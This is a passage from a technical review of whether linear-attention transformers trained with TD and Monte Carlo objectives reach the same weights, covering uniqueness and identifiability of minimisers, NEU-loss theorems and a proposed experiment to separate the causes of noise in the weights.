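The two matrices give identical outputs on every training prompt, but treated as lists of numbers they are 0.95 apart, which is 30 percent of the length of Q^TD. In a picture, the second matrix would show the TD pattern on a faint, regular background that would look the same in every run and under both objectives. The background would weaken as the number of states grows, with entries in the lower blocks of about 0.17 for 3 states, 0.10 for 5 and 0.05 for 10. The authors trained networks at all three sizes.

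This could explain part of what they saw, but they trained with Adam, whose steps can change the z component. Plain gradient descent and Adam can reach different zero-loss solutions even in a toy network with two weights, g and h, and the loss (g + 2h − 5)². When both weights start at zero, plain gradient descent changes h twice as fast as g and ends at g = 1, h = 2. Adam takes steps of nearly equal size in both weights and ends near g = h = 5/3.

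Adam may therefore have produced a different background from the one in the table. The background Adam produces depends on the sizes of the gradients throughout training. With the same network and the same kind of tasks, those sizes could follow similar paths under TD and MC and produce similar backgrounds. In that case the runs would end with the same weights, as the authors speculate, but the prompt and the optimiser would have partly determined those weights.

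The chain-of-thought network of Xie, Chandra and colleagues has flat directions of a simpler kind, and they acknowledge that other weights may produce the same update. In their prompt, the newest column has zeros in place of all its features. Once P has its final pattern, these zeros multiply the first 2d columns of Q whenever the network computes its next output. With three features per state, 60 of the 100 entries of Q then have no effect. They report that these entries stayed small during training, as in their constructed solution, but this is weak evidence for that solution because the objective favors neither large nor small values for them.

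### What could lie behind the "mild noise"

The stray entries that Wang, Chandra and Zhang call noise look similar under the two objectives. Independent noise would not, so the two sets of runs must have something in common, and there are several candidates for what it is.

Sampling noise is the most obvious source of stray entries but a poor explanation for their similarity. The final weights depend on which random tasks came last. This noise should also be stronger under MC. Once the value estimates are exact, the error of an MC target is the discounted sum of all the TD errors along the walk:

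G − v(S) = δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ + …

Because these TD errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the MC targets equals the variance of the TD targets divided by 1 − γ², if we weight states by how often the chain visits them. In the two-state chain, the variance is 0.083 for MC and 0.0625 for TD. At a discount factor of 0.9, the MC variance is 5.3 times the TD variance. Adam reduces the effect of this difference on the weights, but if sampling noise dominated, the MC matrices should still look noisier.

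The pictures also show averages over 20 runs. Averaging shrinks independent noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, but leaves anything common to all runs at full strength. For example, independent noise of 0.1 per entry falls to 0.022, while a common pattern of 0.05 stays at 0.05. Two averages can therefore look very similar even if single runs barely resemble each other. The table assumes that all 40 runs share one pattern and that each run adds its own independent noise.

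| Size of shared pattern relative to independent noise | Correlation between two single runs | Correlation between two averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ¼ | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| ½ | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

If the shared pattern were half the size of the independent noise, the two average pictures would look nearly identical, even though the stray entries of any two runs would have little in common. The reported similarity is therefore good evidence for a shared pattern, but weak evidence that individual runs end up with similar weights.

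Unfinished training could produce such a pattern. Both objectives start from similar weights and may follow similar paths, so stopping both after 20,000 tasks could leave them short of convergence in the same way. Adam's updates at this learning rate are about 0.001 per weight, so 20,000 of them could move a weight by 20, which is far enough. But progress is slow in directions where the loss barely changes, and a network with 30 layers has many of these, since a range of step sizes already gives nearly exact values. The paper shows only the final matrices, so readers cannot tell whether the stray entries were still changing.

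Leftover starting weights might also explain the noise, because training used no weight decay to remove them. Their size is unknown, but Wang, Blaser and colleagues had earlier used standard random (Xavier) initialisation at a tenth of its usual scale. For 11-by-11 matrices, this gives entries with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The part along z, which plain gradient descent would preserve, is about 0.01 per entry. Averaging over 20 independent starts reduces it to about 0.002, which is too small to see next to a diagonal of 1. Leftover weights therefore don't explain visible noise unless the newer runs started from much larger weights or training ended with a very small Q.

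If the TD and MC runs shared their seeds, the leftovers would at least be identical in both averages. The paper lists no seeds and links no code. In their conference slides, Wang, Chandra and Zhang say they trained with MC while "keeping everything else unchanged", which may or may not include the seeds. The code for the earlier TD experiments, *InContextTD*, uses seeds 1 to 30 by default. If they kept this default, both objectives would have used the same seeds, but nothing published confirms it.

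Sharing a seed might also have fixed only the starting weights and the first task. MC training uses many random numbers for its extra walks, so unless the code keeps separate random streams, a TD run and an MC run with the same seed would see different tasks after the first.

The last possible explanation is that the stray entries are part of the solution. The exact TD weights are optimal only in the limit of infinite depth, and a network with finitely many layers can often do better with slightly different weights. For a three-layer network on the two-state chain, TD with step size 1 leaves a mean squared error of 0.0156, averaged over the two states. The best single step size, 1.36, reduces the error to 0.0016.

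Off-diagonal entries can also appear because they reduce the loss. A one-layer network that performs preconditioned TD with the matrix C outputs Cr, while the true values are (I − γT)⁻¹r. If the loss counts all states equally and the rewards are independent and symmetric around zero, the best C is the average of (I − γT)⁻¹ over the tasks. In Boyan's chain, this average has sizeable off-diagonal entries because every task has the same layout and some states regularly follow others. Such entries help less as layers are added, but with 30 layers the error can still be about 4 percent, so small off-diagonal entries reflecting the chain's layout could remain in the upper blocks of Q.

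This trace would appear in every run, whatever the seed, and would be similar but not necessarily identical under the two objectives. MC training minimises the squared error of the values, while TD training solves for weights at which its average correction is zero, and at finite depth the two can lead to different weights. The paper does not compare the stray entries across the depths it tested.

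### A test that would separate the causes

The experiment is small enough that a researcher with a machine like the authors' could repeat it and settle most of these questions within days. The test needs the final weights of all 40 runs, 20 TD and 20 MC, each with a different seed.

The first step is to put each run into a common form. The researcher divides P by its corner entry and multiplies Q by the same number, which removes the arbitrary scale and sign but keeps the step size. Next comes the removal of the flat directions. For each column c of the block A, this means replacing

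c → c − z (z · c)/(z · z),

where z · z = n(1 + γ²), or 9.05 for the main runs. The bottom row of P needs the same correction, as do its other rows and the last column of Q if every entry was free to change. The exact TD weights also have a z component, so any comparison with them requires correcting them too.

The researcher can then measure the distance between every pair of runs: 190 pairs within TD, 190 within MC, and 400 between the two. Distances between runs with the same objective serve as the baseline. For example, if each of the 99 remaining dimensions had independent noise of 0.05, two TD runs would typically be 0.7 apart, which is over a fifth of the length of Q^TD. Without the baseline, a distance of 0.7 between a TD run and an MC run would look like a real difference.

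The average squared distances also give an estimate of how far apart the centres of the two groups are:

(distance between centres)² = D(TD, MC) − ½ D(TD, TD) − ½ D(MC, MC),

where D is the average squared distance over pairs of different runs. With the noise level of the example, 20 runs per objective would be enough to detect centres that lie about 0.1 apart. To judge whether an observed gap could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the labels "TD" and "MC" among the 40 runs several thousand times and recompute the gap each time. The shuffling has to apply to whole runs, because pairs that share a run are not independent.

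Some variations of the experiment would then identify the source of the stray entries.

| Possible cause | Variation | Expected result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | lower the learning rate at the end of training | single runs move closer together |
| Unfinished training | train on several times as many tasks | average pattern changes or fades |
| Starting weights and shared seeds | add MC runs that reuse the TD seeds | runs with the same seed lie closer than other TD–MC pairs |
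| Flat directions | compare distances before and after removing them | much of the common pattern disappears |
| Finite depth | repeat with 5, 10, 30 and 60 layers | average pattern depends on depth, and the TD–MC gap narrows |

It also helps to report distances with the flat directions left in. If the two groups coincide only after these directions are removed, the objectives have led to the same function on the training prompts with different weights, and the speculation that the runs reach the same place would be literally false. If the groups coincide both before and after, the speculation would have strong support. If they remain apart even after the removal, and the gap does not shrink with depth, the two objectives have produced different solutions that look alike only when rescaled.

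## When a training loss has only one minimiser

Two training runs that both reach the lowest loss can end at very different weights, unless the loss has only one minimiser. In that case, if two runs end at different weights, at least one of them did not reach the lowest loss. Researchers have found all the minimisers for a single layer of linear attention that learns linear regression from its prompt. This case resembles the TD experiment, but training minimises an ordinary squared error, without the bootstrapping that complicates TD.

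### One layer that learns regression

For in-context linear regression, each task is a hidden vector w of d numbers. The prompt contains n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels yᵢ = w · xᵢ + noise, followed by a query input x. The network has to predict w · x. For every prompt, the training program draws a new w and new inputs from the standard normal distribution and adds noise of variance s to the labels.

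Each context column zᵢ of the prompt stacks an input on its label, and the query column has a zero in place of the label. P and Q therefore have d + 1 rows. The layer works as in the TD experiment, and its prediction again appears in the bottom right-hand cell. Apart from a sign, it is

ŷ = bᵀ G A x, with G = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where b is the bottom row of P and A consists of the first d columns of Q.

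Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, and Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, independently proved that the lowest loss belongs to a layer that performs one step of gradient descent. The step starts from an estimate of zero and reduces the squared error on the context examples, which gives the estimate

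ŵ = α h, with h = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

In the weights that do this, P has a 1 in its bottom right-hand corner, Q has α in its first d diagonal entries, and all other entries of both matrices are zero.

The proof by Mahankali and colleagues starts from the best prediction any method could make from the context. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the estimate to allow for noise, gives this prediction. For a single layer of linear attention, the loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's estimate and the ridge estimate. The layer cannot reduce this distance to zero, because ridge regression requires a matrix inverse and the layer can only multiply and add.

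The main step is to replace the ridge estimate in this formula with αh, for one particular α, and show that the loss changes only by a constant. This works because the data has two symmetries. Flipping the sign of w and of the noise flips every label but doesn't change the distribution of prompts, so half of the terms in the gradient average to zero. Rotating the inputs and w together also preserves this distribution, so the remaining averages must be multiples of the identity matrix. The ridge estimate and h therefore have the same effect on the gradient, up to a constant factor.

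The loss is now a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's estimate and αh. The layer can make that distance zero, so a configuration is a global minimiser exactly when its estimate is αh.

### The best step size, and what noise does to it

The value of α follows from three averages. For a standard normal query, the mean squared error of the prediction is

E‖αh − w‖² = α² E‖h‖² − 2α E[h · w] + E‖w‖².

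Both E‖w‖² and E[h · w] equal d. E‖h‖² is larger, d(n + d + 1 + s)/n, because a finite sample of inputs is never perfectly balanced and the noise adds to the spread. The error is therefore a parabola in α with its lowest point at

α = n / (n + d + 1 + s),

where the error is d(1 − α). The table gives values for n = 20 and d = 5. A network that always predicted zero would have an error of 5.

| Label noise s | Best step α | Error at the best step | Error at α = 1 |
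|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.769 | 1.15 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.741 | 1.30 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.435 | 2.83 | 6.50 |

Noise in the data thus moves the minimiser but does not change its form. Unlike the random scatter between training runs, this noise shifts the target of every run by the same amount, and longer training does not remove it. It would also not show in the rescaled pictures of the TD and MC experiment, which leave out the step size.

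Mahankali and colleagues also made a larger change, replacing the linear targets with random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random weights. If the distribution of these functions has the same two symmetries, the minimiser is still one step of gradient descent for linear regression, and only the step size can change. They suggest this is probably because the layer's design prevents the network from using any more complex structure in the labels. As noted earlier, the network's design may also explain part of the agreement between TD and MC.

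Changing the inputs has a stronger effect. If their coordinates have different variances λ₁, …, λ_d, the minimiser found by Ahn and colleagues for noiseless labels takes a different step along each one:

αⱼ = 1 / ((n + 1)λⱼ/n + (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/n).

With n = 20, d = 5, and a variance of 4 in one coordinate and 1 in the others, the step is 0.217 in the first coordinate and 0.690 in the rest. This is preconditioned gradient descent with the preconditioner stored in the weights, not computed from the prompt. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) point out in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that the trained layer therefore fails when a new prompt has inputs on a different scale. Doubling all the inputs in the context and the query should double the prediction, but the layer's prediction grows eightfold, which is four times too large.

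### One rule, many weights

The theorem of Mahankali and colleagues proves that the prediction rule is unique, but the weights can still vary. When d = 5, the prediction depends on only 36 of the 72 entries in P and Q. The first d rows of P and the last column of Q can contain anything, since no later layer uses what they produce. Multiplying P by a nonzero constant and dividing Q by the same constant also leaves the prediction unchanged.

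What about the 36 entries that matter? Apart from scale, they are unique if d is at least 2. To see why, write aⱼ for column j of A. It determines how the prediction depends on coordinate j of the query. It enters the prediction only through the matrix baⱼᵀ, and since G is symmetric, baⱼᵀ and its transpose have the same effect. The optimal rule multiplies label yᵢ by entry j of xᵢ. There are exactly two ways to get this product from a single b and aⱼ:

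- b picks out the label, and aⱼ picks out entry j of the input.
- b picks out entry j of the input, and aⱼ picks out the label.

A mixture of the two would need a matrix of rank two, but baⱼᵀ always has rank one. All columns of A share the same b, so b cannot pick out entry 1 of the input for one column and entry 2 for another. With two or more coordinates, only the version in which b picks out the label works for all of them.

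With d = 1, both versions work and predict αhx for every prompt. In one, P passes on labels and Q compares inputs, while in the other P passes on inputs and Q compares the query with labels. No rescaling turns one into the other, and someone reading the weights would describe two different mechanisms.

### From having a minimiser to reaching it

Training may not find the minimiser, even if it is unique. The loss multiplies P by Q and is not convex, so training could stall elsewhere. For example, the gradient vanishes when b and A are both zero, because the gradient with respect to each contains the other as a factor.

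Zhang and colleagues proved that training reaches the minimiser from a suitable start. They studied gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over unlimited noiseless prompts. P starts with a single nonzero entry σ > 0 in its corner. Q starts with a random block of overall size σ for the inputs and zeros elsewhere. The block must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. σ must also be small enough, which means below about 0.83 for n = 20 and d = 5.

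This initialisation already builds in much of the solution. Every entry that is zero in the solution starts at zero and stays there, because the sign symmetry of the data makes its gradient zero. The positive corner also selects one of the two signs. The initialisation is also "balanced", meaning that the corner of P equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the block of Q.

Gradient flow preserves that balance, which determines the scale. For n = 20 and d = 5, the corner ends at 1.31 and the diagonal of Q at 0.586, with a product of 0.769. If the squared sizes of P and Q initially differed by 1 and the flow still reached a minimum with the same pattern of zeros, the two numbers would be about 1.51 and 0.51, but their product, and therefore the prediction, would be the same.

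Zhang and colleagues left open whether training converges from other random starts. Their theorem also does not cover training on a finite number of prompts or training with Adam, which does not preserve the balance.

### A task description adds minimisers

A training loss can have more minimisers when the prompt contains more information. In *Task Descriptors Help Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Huang and Ge (2025) gave each task's inputs their own mean μ and repeated μ in every column of the prompt. The layer can then subtract μ from the context inputs before using them.

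They found infinitely many global minimisers even after allowing for scale. One block of Q compares the μ in a context column with the μ in the query column, and these are the same vector. Adding a skew-symmetric matrix U (one that changes sign when transposed) to that block changes the score by μᵀUμ, which is always zero. With d = 5, this adds ten directions in which the loss is constant.

Huang and Ge trained from a balanced start like the one above, with symmetric blocks in Q. Gradient flow keeps the block for μ symmetric, so no U can appear, and the run converges to one particular minimiser. Training on two objectives with this prompt and this kind of start could therefore give the same U even if neither loss is lower at one value of U than at another.

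They trained with Adam on five-dimensional inputs, with between 100 and 600 examples per prompt. The trained weights had the predicted form of four blocks, each a multiple of the identity, and two of the blocks shrank towards zero as the number of examples grew. They plotted Q multiplied by the corner of P, which is the normalisation suggested earlier for the TD and MC weights.

### Data from Markov chains

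The states of a Markov chain lack the convenient symmetries of independent normal inputs. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied prompts in which each example is a short sequence of zeros and ones. The first d states are the input, and the next state is the label. The sequences in a prompt share transition probabilities, which vary between prompts.

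A one-layer network's prediction depends on its weights only through products of an entry of b and an entry of A. Ding and colleagues treat each distinguishable combination of these products as a separate variable that can take any value. In this larger space the loss is strictly convex and has exactly one minimiser, X*, for which they give a formula.

The difficulty is to get back from X* to actual weights. For d = 1, this amounts to factoring a quadratic. The three variables are the coefficients of

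(b₁ + b₂t)(a₁ + a₂t),

where (b₁, b₂) comes from P and (a₁, a₂) from Q. Take a prompt of 20 sequences, each starting in state 1 with probability ½. Their formula then gives

0.010 + 1.286t + 0.314t² ≈ (0.008 + t)(1.284 + 0.314t).

Either factor can go into P and the other into Q, so there are two minimisers, apart from scale. The same exchange occurs in regression with d = 1, and in both cases the enlarged problem has one solution while the network has two.

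Longer sequences create the opposite problem. The network has (d + 1)² relevant weights, but the enlarged space has d(d + 1)(d + 2)/2 dimensions. For d = 2 that is 9 weights for 12 variables, and for d = 4 it is 25 weights for 60. Most points in the enlarged space then correspond to no weights, and Ding and colleagues give an example in which X* is one of them. In that case, the best weights are those whose products come closest to X*, as measured by the loss. Strict convexity no longer guarantees a single best set of weights, because the points the network can reach form a curved surface.

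The paper also proves that recovering weights from X* is NP-hard as d grows, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This worst-case result concerns solving the equations for the weights. It does not show that gradient training fails on typical data, or that the loss has several minimisers.

In one respect, this case is a better guide to the TD experiment than normal inputs are. The experiment's context columns also contain transition probabilities and one-hot features, whose averages are not zero, so the sign and rotation arguments do not apply. Proving that TD or MC training has a unique solution would require other methods.

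### More than one layer

Results for deeper networks are weaker. Ahn and colleagues restricted every layer to the form that performs preconditioned gradient descent. For two layers with symmetric preconditioners and standard normal inputs, they proved that some global minimiser has diagonal preconditioners. For any number of layers, they showed only that the gradient becomes arbitrarily small for certain weights of the expected form, which does not prove that these weights are minimisers.

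Separate layers also bring a new ambiguity. Suppose two layers each take a plain gradient step, with sizes α₁ and α₂. The remaining error contains the factor (1 − α₁λ)(1 − α₂λ), where λ is the variance of the context inputs in some direction. Because λ varies, the best two steps have different sizes, and swapping them gives the same prediction, so even this simple network has two best configurations.

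A looped Transformer avoids this because its layers share their weights. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, analysed one with L loops and noiseless labels. They fixed the corner of P at 1, which removes the scale symmetry, and let only the rest of its bottom row, u, and the input block of Q, A, vary. For long enough prompts, they proved that every global minimiser has u = 0. They also proved that A lies between (1 − c) and (1 + c) times the inverse covariance of the inputs, where

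c = 8 (8Ld²/√n)^(1/(2L)).

The theorem confines all global minimisers to a band that narrows as n grows. Several could lie inside that band, so the theorem does not prove that there is only one, although the paper refers to "the global minimizer". Uniqueness is easy to prove only in a special case, where the inputs are standard normal and A is a number α times the identity. The loss is then an average of terms (1 − αλ)²ᴸ, so it is strictly convex in α and has only one minimiser.

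The band is also very wide unless prompts are unrealistically long. With d = 5 and L = 2, the theorem first applies at about 41 million examples per prompt, and c is then 4, so the lower limit is negative. Narrowing the band to 10 percent either way would take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ examples. In the experiments with d = 5, however, A came very close to the identity even when the prompt had fewer examples than dimensions.

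The same paper proves a convergence theorem for standard normal inputs, with the flow starting from u = 0. The gradient cannot vanish while the loss is above a certain level, so the flow cannot get stuck there. The theorem shows that A gets close to a minimiser, but not that it converges to one exactly. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) later improved the estimate of the loss. It shows that the original bound for many loops was worse than the loss of about d²/n that a single layer achieves, and that the best looped network does better than one layer with two or more loops.

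### When the function determines the weights

All these results start from a loss. A related question is whether two networks that compute exactly the same function must have the same weights. If so, the weights are identifiable, and a unique prediction rule would also fix the weights. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, answered this for linear attention without a mask or skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In the notation used here, they proved the following for one layer and inputs of at least two columns:

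- If the layer's output is always zero, then P or Q is zero, and the other can be anything.
- If P and Q both have rank one, there are two solutions up to scale. Writing P = hvᵀ and Q = kqᵀ, the other solution exchanges v and k.
- In every other case, P and Q are unique up to scale.

The same exchange of v and k appeared in regression and in Markov data with d = 1. It does not arise for the TD weights when states have two or more features, because Q^TD then has rank d.

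Henry and colleagues combined a deep network's matrices into "virtual weights". They rewrote each layer's attention matrix in terms of the original input and multiplied all the value matrices, which play the role of P, into one. The virtual weights are unique up to scale if the input has at least three columns, the combined value matrix is not zero, every combined attention matrix has rank two or more, and none after the first layer is skew-symmetric. Almost all networks with more than one dimension per layer meet these conditions. If the hidden layers all have the same width and the input and output are at least as wide, the individual matrices can in general differ only by a change of coordinates between layers that the next layer undoes. Splitting an attention matrix into keys and queries adds the ambiguity described earlier.

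Softmax removes the scale symmetry. For one layer, it has been proved that the function determines P and Q completely unless the function is always zero. For deeper softmax networks, the virtual weights are conjectured to be unique in almost all cases, and numerical tests on two-layer networks were consistent with this.

They also expect skip connections to break the scale symmetry, but the layers discussed here have skip connections and keep the symmetry, because P and Q still enter only through a product.

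Identifiability requires a match in every output cell for every possible input, but a training loss depends on far fewer of these outputs. These theorems therefore don't rule out the flat directions in the TD experiment, which change the function only on prompts that never appear in training.

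## When two objectives share a minimiser

Knowing every minimiser of one loss does not tell us where training on another objective will end. TD and MC are especially hard to compare because the TD update is not the gradient of any objective, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Wang, Chandra and Zhang avoid this problem by looking for weights where the average training step is zero, a condition that applies to both rules.

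### The size of the average step

Write f(s) for the network's output when the query is state s, and ∇f(s) for its gradient with respect to the weights θ. The norm of the expected update (NEU) is then

TD: J(θ) = ‖E[(R + γf(s′) − f(s)) ∇f(s)]‖

MC: J′(θ) = ‖E[(G − f(s)) ∇f(s)]‖

The average E runs over tasks, queries and whatever follows the query, and the norm sums the absolute values of the entries. Earlier work used the NEU loss only for linear value estimates, and Wang, Chandra and Zhang extended it to arbitrary networks.

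Take a one-layer network on the two-state chain, and let the step size α be its only adjustable weight. Its output is α for A and 0 for B, so only queries about A produce a gradient. The average target for A is 1 + α/4 under TD and 1.5 under MC. If half the queries are about A, the two losses are

J = ½ |1 − ¾α| and J′ = ½ |1.5 − α|.

The TD loss is zero at α = 4/3, and the MC loss is zero at α = 3/2. The TD weights, θ^TD, have α = 1, where the TD loss is 0.125 and the MC loss is 0.25. At this depth, θ^TD therefore minimises neither loss, and the two objectives have different minimisers.

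Having zero NEU loss is also a weaker condition than being at a minimum of an ordinary loss. The average MC step is in the direction of steepest descent on the mean squared error of the value estimates, so J′ is zero at every minimum of that error, but also at every saddle point and maximum. For TD, a zero means only that the average update is zero.

### Why both losses vanish at the TD weights

Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved that J(θ^TD) and J′(θ^TD) both tend to zero as the number of layers L grows. Neither loss can be negative, so they call θ^TD a global minimiser of both in the limit.

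The proof treats the error and the gradient separately. With one-hot features, the network's estimate after L layers is w_L = r + γTr + … + (γT)ᴸ⁻¹r, where T again contains the transition probabilities and r the rewards. Putting this estimate into the average TD error cancels all terms but one:

r + γTw_L − w_L = (γT)ᴸ r.

Multiplying by T only averages the rewards, so this error is at most γᴸ times the largest reward. The average MC error is

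v − w_L = (γT)ᴸ v,

which is at most γᴸ times the largest value.

The result could still fail if the gradient grew faster than the error shrinks. All L layers share the same weights, so a small change to them acts L times. In the paper's proof, the derivative of each context entry in the bottom row grows by at most a constant per layer. The query cell accumulates these derivatives, which gives a bound proportional to 1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2, plus a smaller term. Since γᴸ eventually shrinks faster than L² grows, their product tends to zero.

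The bound can take many layers to become small. At γ = 0.9, the factor γᴸL(L + 1)/2 is about 20 at 30 layers and 3.3 at 60, and it falls below 1 only at 76. The bound also contains constants in the hundreds, so it doesn't show that the losses are small at the depth used in the experiments.

Correcting one step of the proof improves the bound. The appendix gives the context part of the bottom row as r − wₗ. In the two-state chain, that would be zero after one layer, but the row then contains 0.25 in both columns. The correct expression is (γT)ˡr, which still satisfies the inequality used in the proof, so the theorem holds. This expression also shrinks with every layer. Using it in the same recursion shows that the gradient stays bounded at every depth, so both losses fall at least as fast as a constant times γᴸ.

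The cancellation depends little on the specific TD weights. Any network that outputs the exact value for every prompt has an average error of zero under both rules, because r + γTv − v = 0 and v − v = 0. If its gradient is finite, both NEU losses are zero. The two objectives share a solution because they have the same correct answer and a deep enough network can produce it.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang need several conditions to get there:

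- All layers share one P and one Q.
- Only the restricted set of entries can vary, and the corner of P stays at 1.
- The features are one-hot, so a linear estimate can represent any value function.
- The prompt lists every state with its exact average successor, so it contains all the information needed to compute the values.
- The number of layers goes to infinity.

For MC, the same formulas go further than the corollary and show that the mean squared error of the values at θ^TD is at most γ²ᴸ times the largest squared value. This error tends to zero, the lowest it can be, so in the limit θ^TD minimises the ordinary MC loss as well as the size of MC's average step.

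### An invariant set, and two later theorems

Wang, Blaser and colleagues had earlier taken a different approach to a single layer trained by TD. They considered all configurations in which P has one nonzero entry, η, in its bottom right-hand corner, and Q has the form

```
⎡ c I   0   0 ⎤
⎢ c′I   0   0 ⎥
⎣  0    0   0 ⎦
```

They proved that these configurations form an invariant set, so average TD training never leaves the set once it enters. The proof assumes that the features are random, independent of the chain and its rewards, and have a distribution that stays the same under any reordering or change of sign. Because of these symmetries, updates to entries outside the pattern average to zero, and the average update within each block is a multiple of the identity.

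With c′ = 0 and suitable signs, the layer performs one step of TD. With c′ = −c, it performs one step of residual gradient from an estimate of zero, so the invariant set contains both algorithms. The set also contains the network with η = c = c′ = 0, which outputs zero for every input. The paper leaves open whether training reaches the set, and whether it then goes to the part with c′ = 0.

The symmetry argument appears to work for MC too, since the observed return does not depend on how the states are described. But it does not cover the experiment with two objectives, because that experiment's fixed one-hot features change when their signs flip, which breaks the argument's assumption.

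The two theorems from 2026 again concern the average training step, but only for TD. Xie, Chandra and colleagues studied the one-layer network that writes out intermediate estimates. Their loss averages the TD step over the observed transitions of a trajectory rather than over the true chain, and their features need not be one-hot. If each trajectory is long enough, then with high probability this loss tends to zero at their TD weights as the network generates more steps. All the trajectories come from a single task, whereas the experiments used many tasks.

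The theorem holds for every step size in an interval, which runs from 0 to 0.125 in the two-state chain with one-hot features. The step size is part of the weights, so the theorem gives a continuous family of minimisers.

For softmax attention, Xie, Chen and colleagues require the attention of each state to fall mostly on transitions out of that same state, as described earlier. Their bound on the NEU loss has one part that shrinks with depth and another that shrinks with the context length n, plus a term proportional to

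L(2 + γ)²ᴸ / n.

This last term grows extremely fast with depth. At γ = 0.9, its numerator is about 1,800 for the three layers in the paper's experiments and 1.7 × 10²⁹ for 30 layers. The proof therefore takes the context length to infinity first, then the depth.

| Result | Network | What the authors proved | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Blaser and colleagues | one linear layer | average training cannot leave a certain set | TD |
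| Wang, Chandra and Zhang | looped linear layers | NEU loss tends to zero with depth | TD and MC |
| Xie, Chandra and colleagues | one linear layer with chain of thought | average step on observed data tends to zero with the number of generated steps | TD |
| Xie, Chen and colleagues | looped softmax layers | NEU loss tends to zero as context, then depth, grows | TD |

### How many minimisers the limit allows

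Wang, Chandra and Zhang describe θ^TD only as "one of the global minimizers". New calculations, not in their paper, give an idea of how many others there are.

Start by multiplying Q^TD by a positive number c, which changes the step size. Each layer then multiplies the remaining error by (1 − c)I + cγT, so the largest error shrinks by at least the factor

|1 − c| + cγ.

This factor is below 1 for every c between 0 and 2/(1 + γ), which is about 1.05 when γ = 0.9. The gradient stays bounded for the same reason as before. Every such c therefore drives both NEU losses to zero, so θ^TD is one point on a line of minimisers.

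| c | Error bound per layer | After 30 layers | After 300 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.740 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.215 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.042 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1.05 | 0.995 | 0.860 | 0.222 |

All four networks become exact in the limit of infinite depth, but their error bounds differ widely at 30 layers. For c up to 1, the bound equals the true error whenever all states have the same value. Networks that are equally good under the theorem can therefore differ in accuracy at finite depth.

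The step size can also be a matrix C = I + E, in which case the blocks −I and I in Q become −Cᵀ and Cᵀ. The error still shrinks in every task if the absolute values in each row of E add up to less than (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is 0.053 at γ = 0.9. With five states, E has 25 entries that can vary independently within this limit. This gives a 25-dimensional region of minimisers around θ^TD, in addition to the flat directions described earlier.

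An infinitely deep network that performs residual gradient also has zero NEU loss under both objectives. With exact averages in the prompt, residual gradient is gradient descent on the squared length of r − (I − γT)w, which is zero only at the true values. For five states and γ = 0.9, it converges in every task at any step size up to 0.19. The theorem therefore cannot explain why training produced TD instead.

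Finite depth is a plausible explanation. On the two-state chain, the true values are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. After three layers with step size 1, TD gives 1.375 and 0.375, while residual gradient gives about 1.08 and 0.08. The difference grows with the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, in a chain that visits all states equally often, a TD layer removes 10 percent of the error common to all states, while a residual gradient layer with step size 1 removes 1 percent. After 30 layers, 4 percent of that error remains under TD and 74 percent under residual gradient.

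Another new check concerns the unrestricted network, in which every entry of P and Q can vary. If every entry is zero, the network outputs zero for every query, so its errors are large. But the gradient is also zero, because every term in the output contains P multiplied by Q. Both NEU losses are therefore exactly zero at any depth.

The restricted space excludes this network by fixing the corner of P at 1. The network is also not a minimum of the squared value error, because a small step towards the TD weights lowers that error. A global minimiser of the NEU loss is therefore not necessarily a good network. The TD weights are good because their value estimates become exact.

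### When the true values are out of reach

A target is realisable if the network can represent it exactly. If the true values are realisable, TD and MC can both converge to them. Otherwise, the network can only approximate them, and the two rules can converge to different approximations.

Suppose that the two-state chain has a single feature, equal to 1 in A and 2 in B, so that the estimates must be w and 2w. No w gives the true values of 1.5 and 0.5. MC picks the best fit in mean squared error:

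w = (1 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.5) / (1² + 2²) = 0.5.

TD stops where the average of the TD error times the feature is zero. From either state, the average next feature is 1.5, and discounting halves it to 0.75. The condition is therefore

1 × (1 + 0.75w − w) + 2 × (0.75w − 2w) = 0,

which gives w = 4/11, or about 0.364.

| Features | MC estimates for A and B | TD estimates for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| single feature (1, 2) | 0.5 and 1 | 0.364 and 0.727 |
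| one-hot | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |

More data or longer training would not close the gap in the first row. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD converges when it learns from one endless trajectory of the chain. They also proved that its root mean squared error at the limit, weighted by how often the chain visits each state, is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any linear estimate can achieve. In the example, TD's error is 0.82 and the smallest possible is 0.79, a ratio of 1.04. The bound allows a ratio of up to 2 in this case, and up to 10 at γ = 0.9. If the smallest possible error is zero, TD's error must also be zero, and TD and MC agree.

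The same example explains why the chain-of-thought theorem has no general counterpart for MC. Let that network have this single feature, and let the numbers q₁ and q₂ in its Q matrix scale the current and next features. On a long trajectory, its estimate settles at

w = 0.5 / (2.5q₁ − 1.125q₂).

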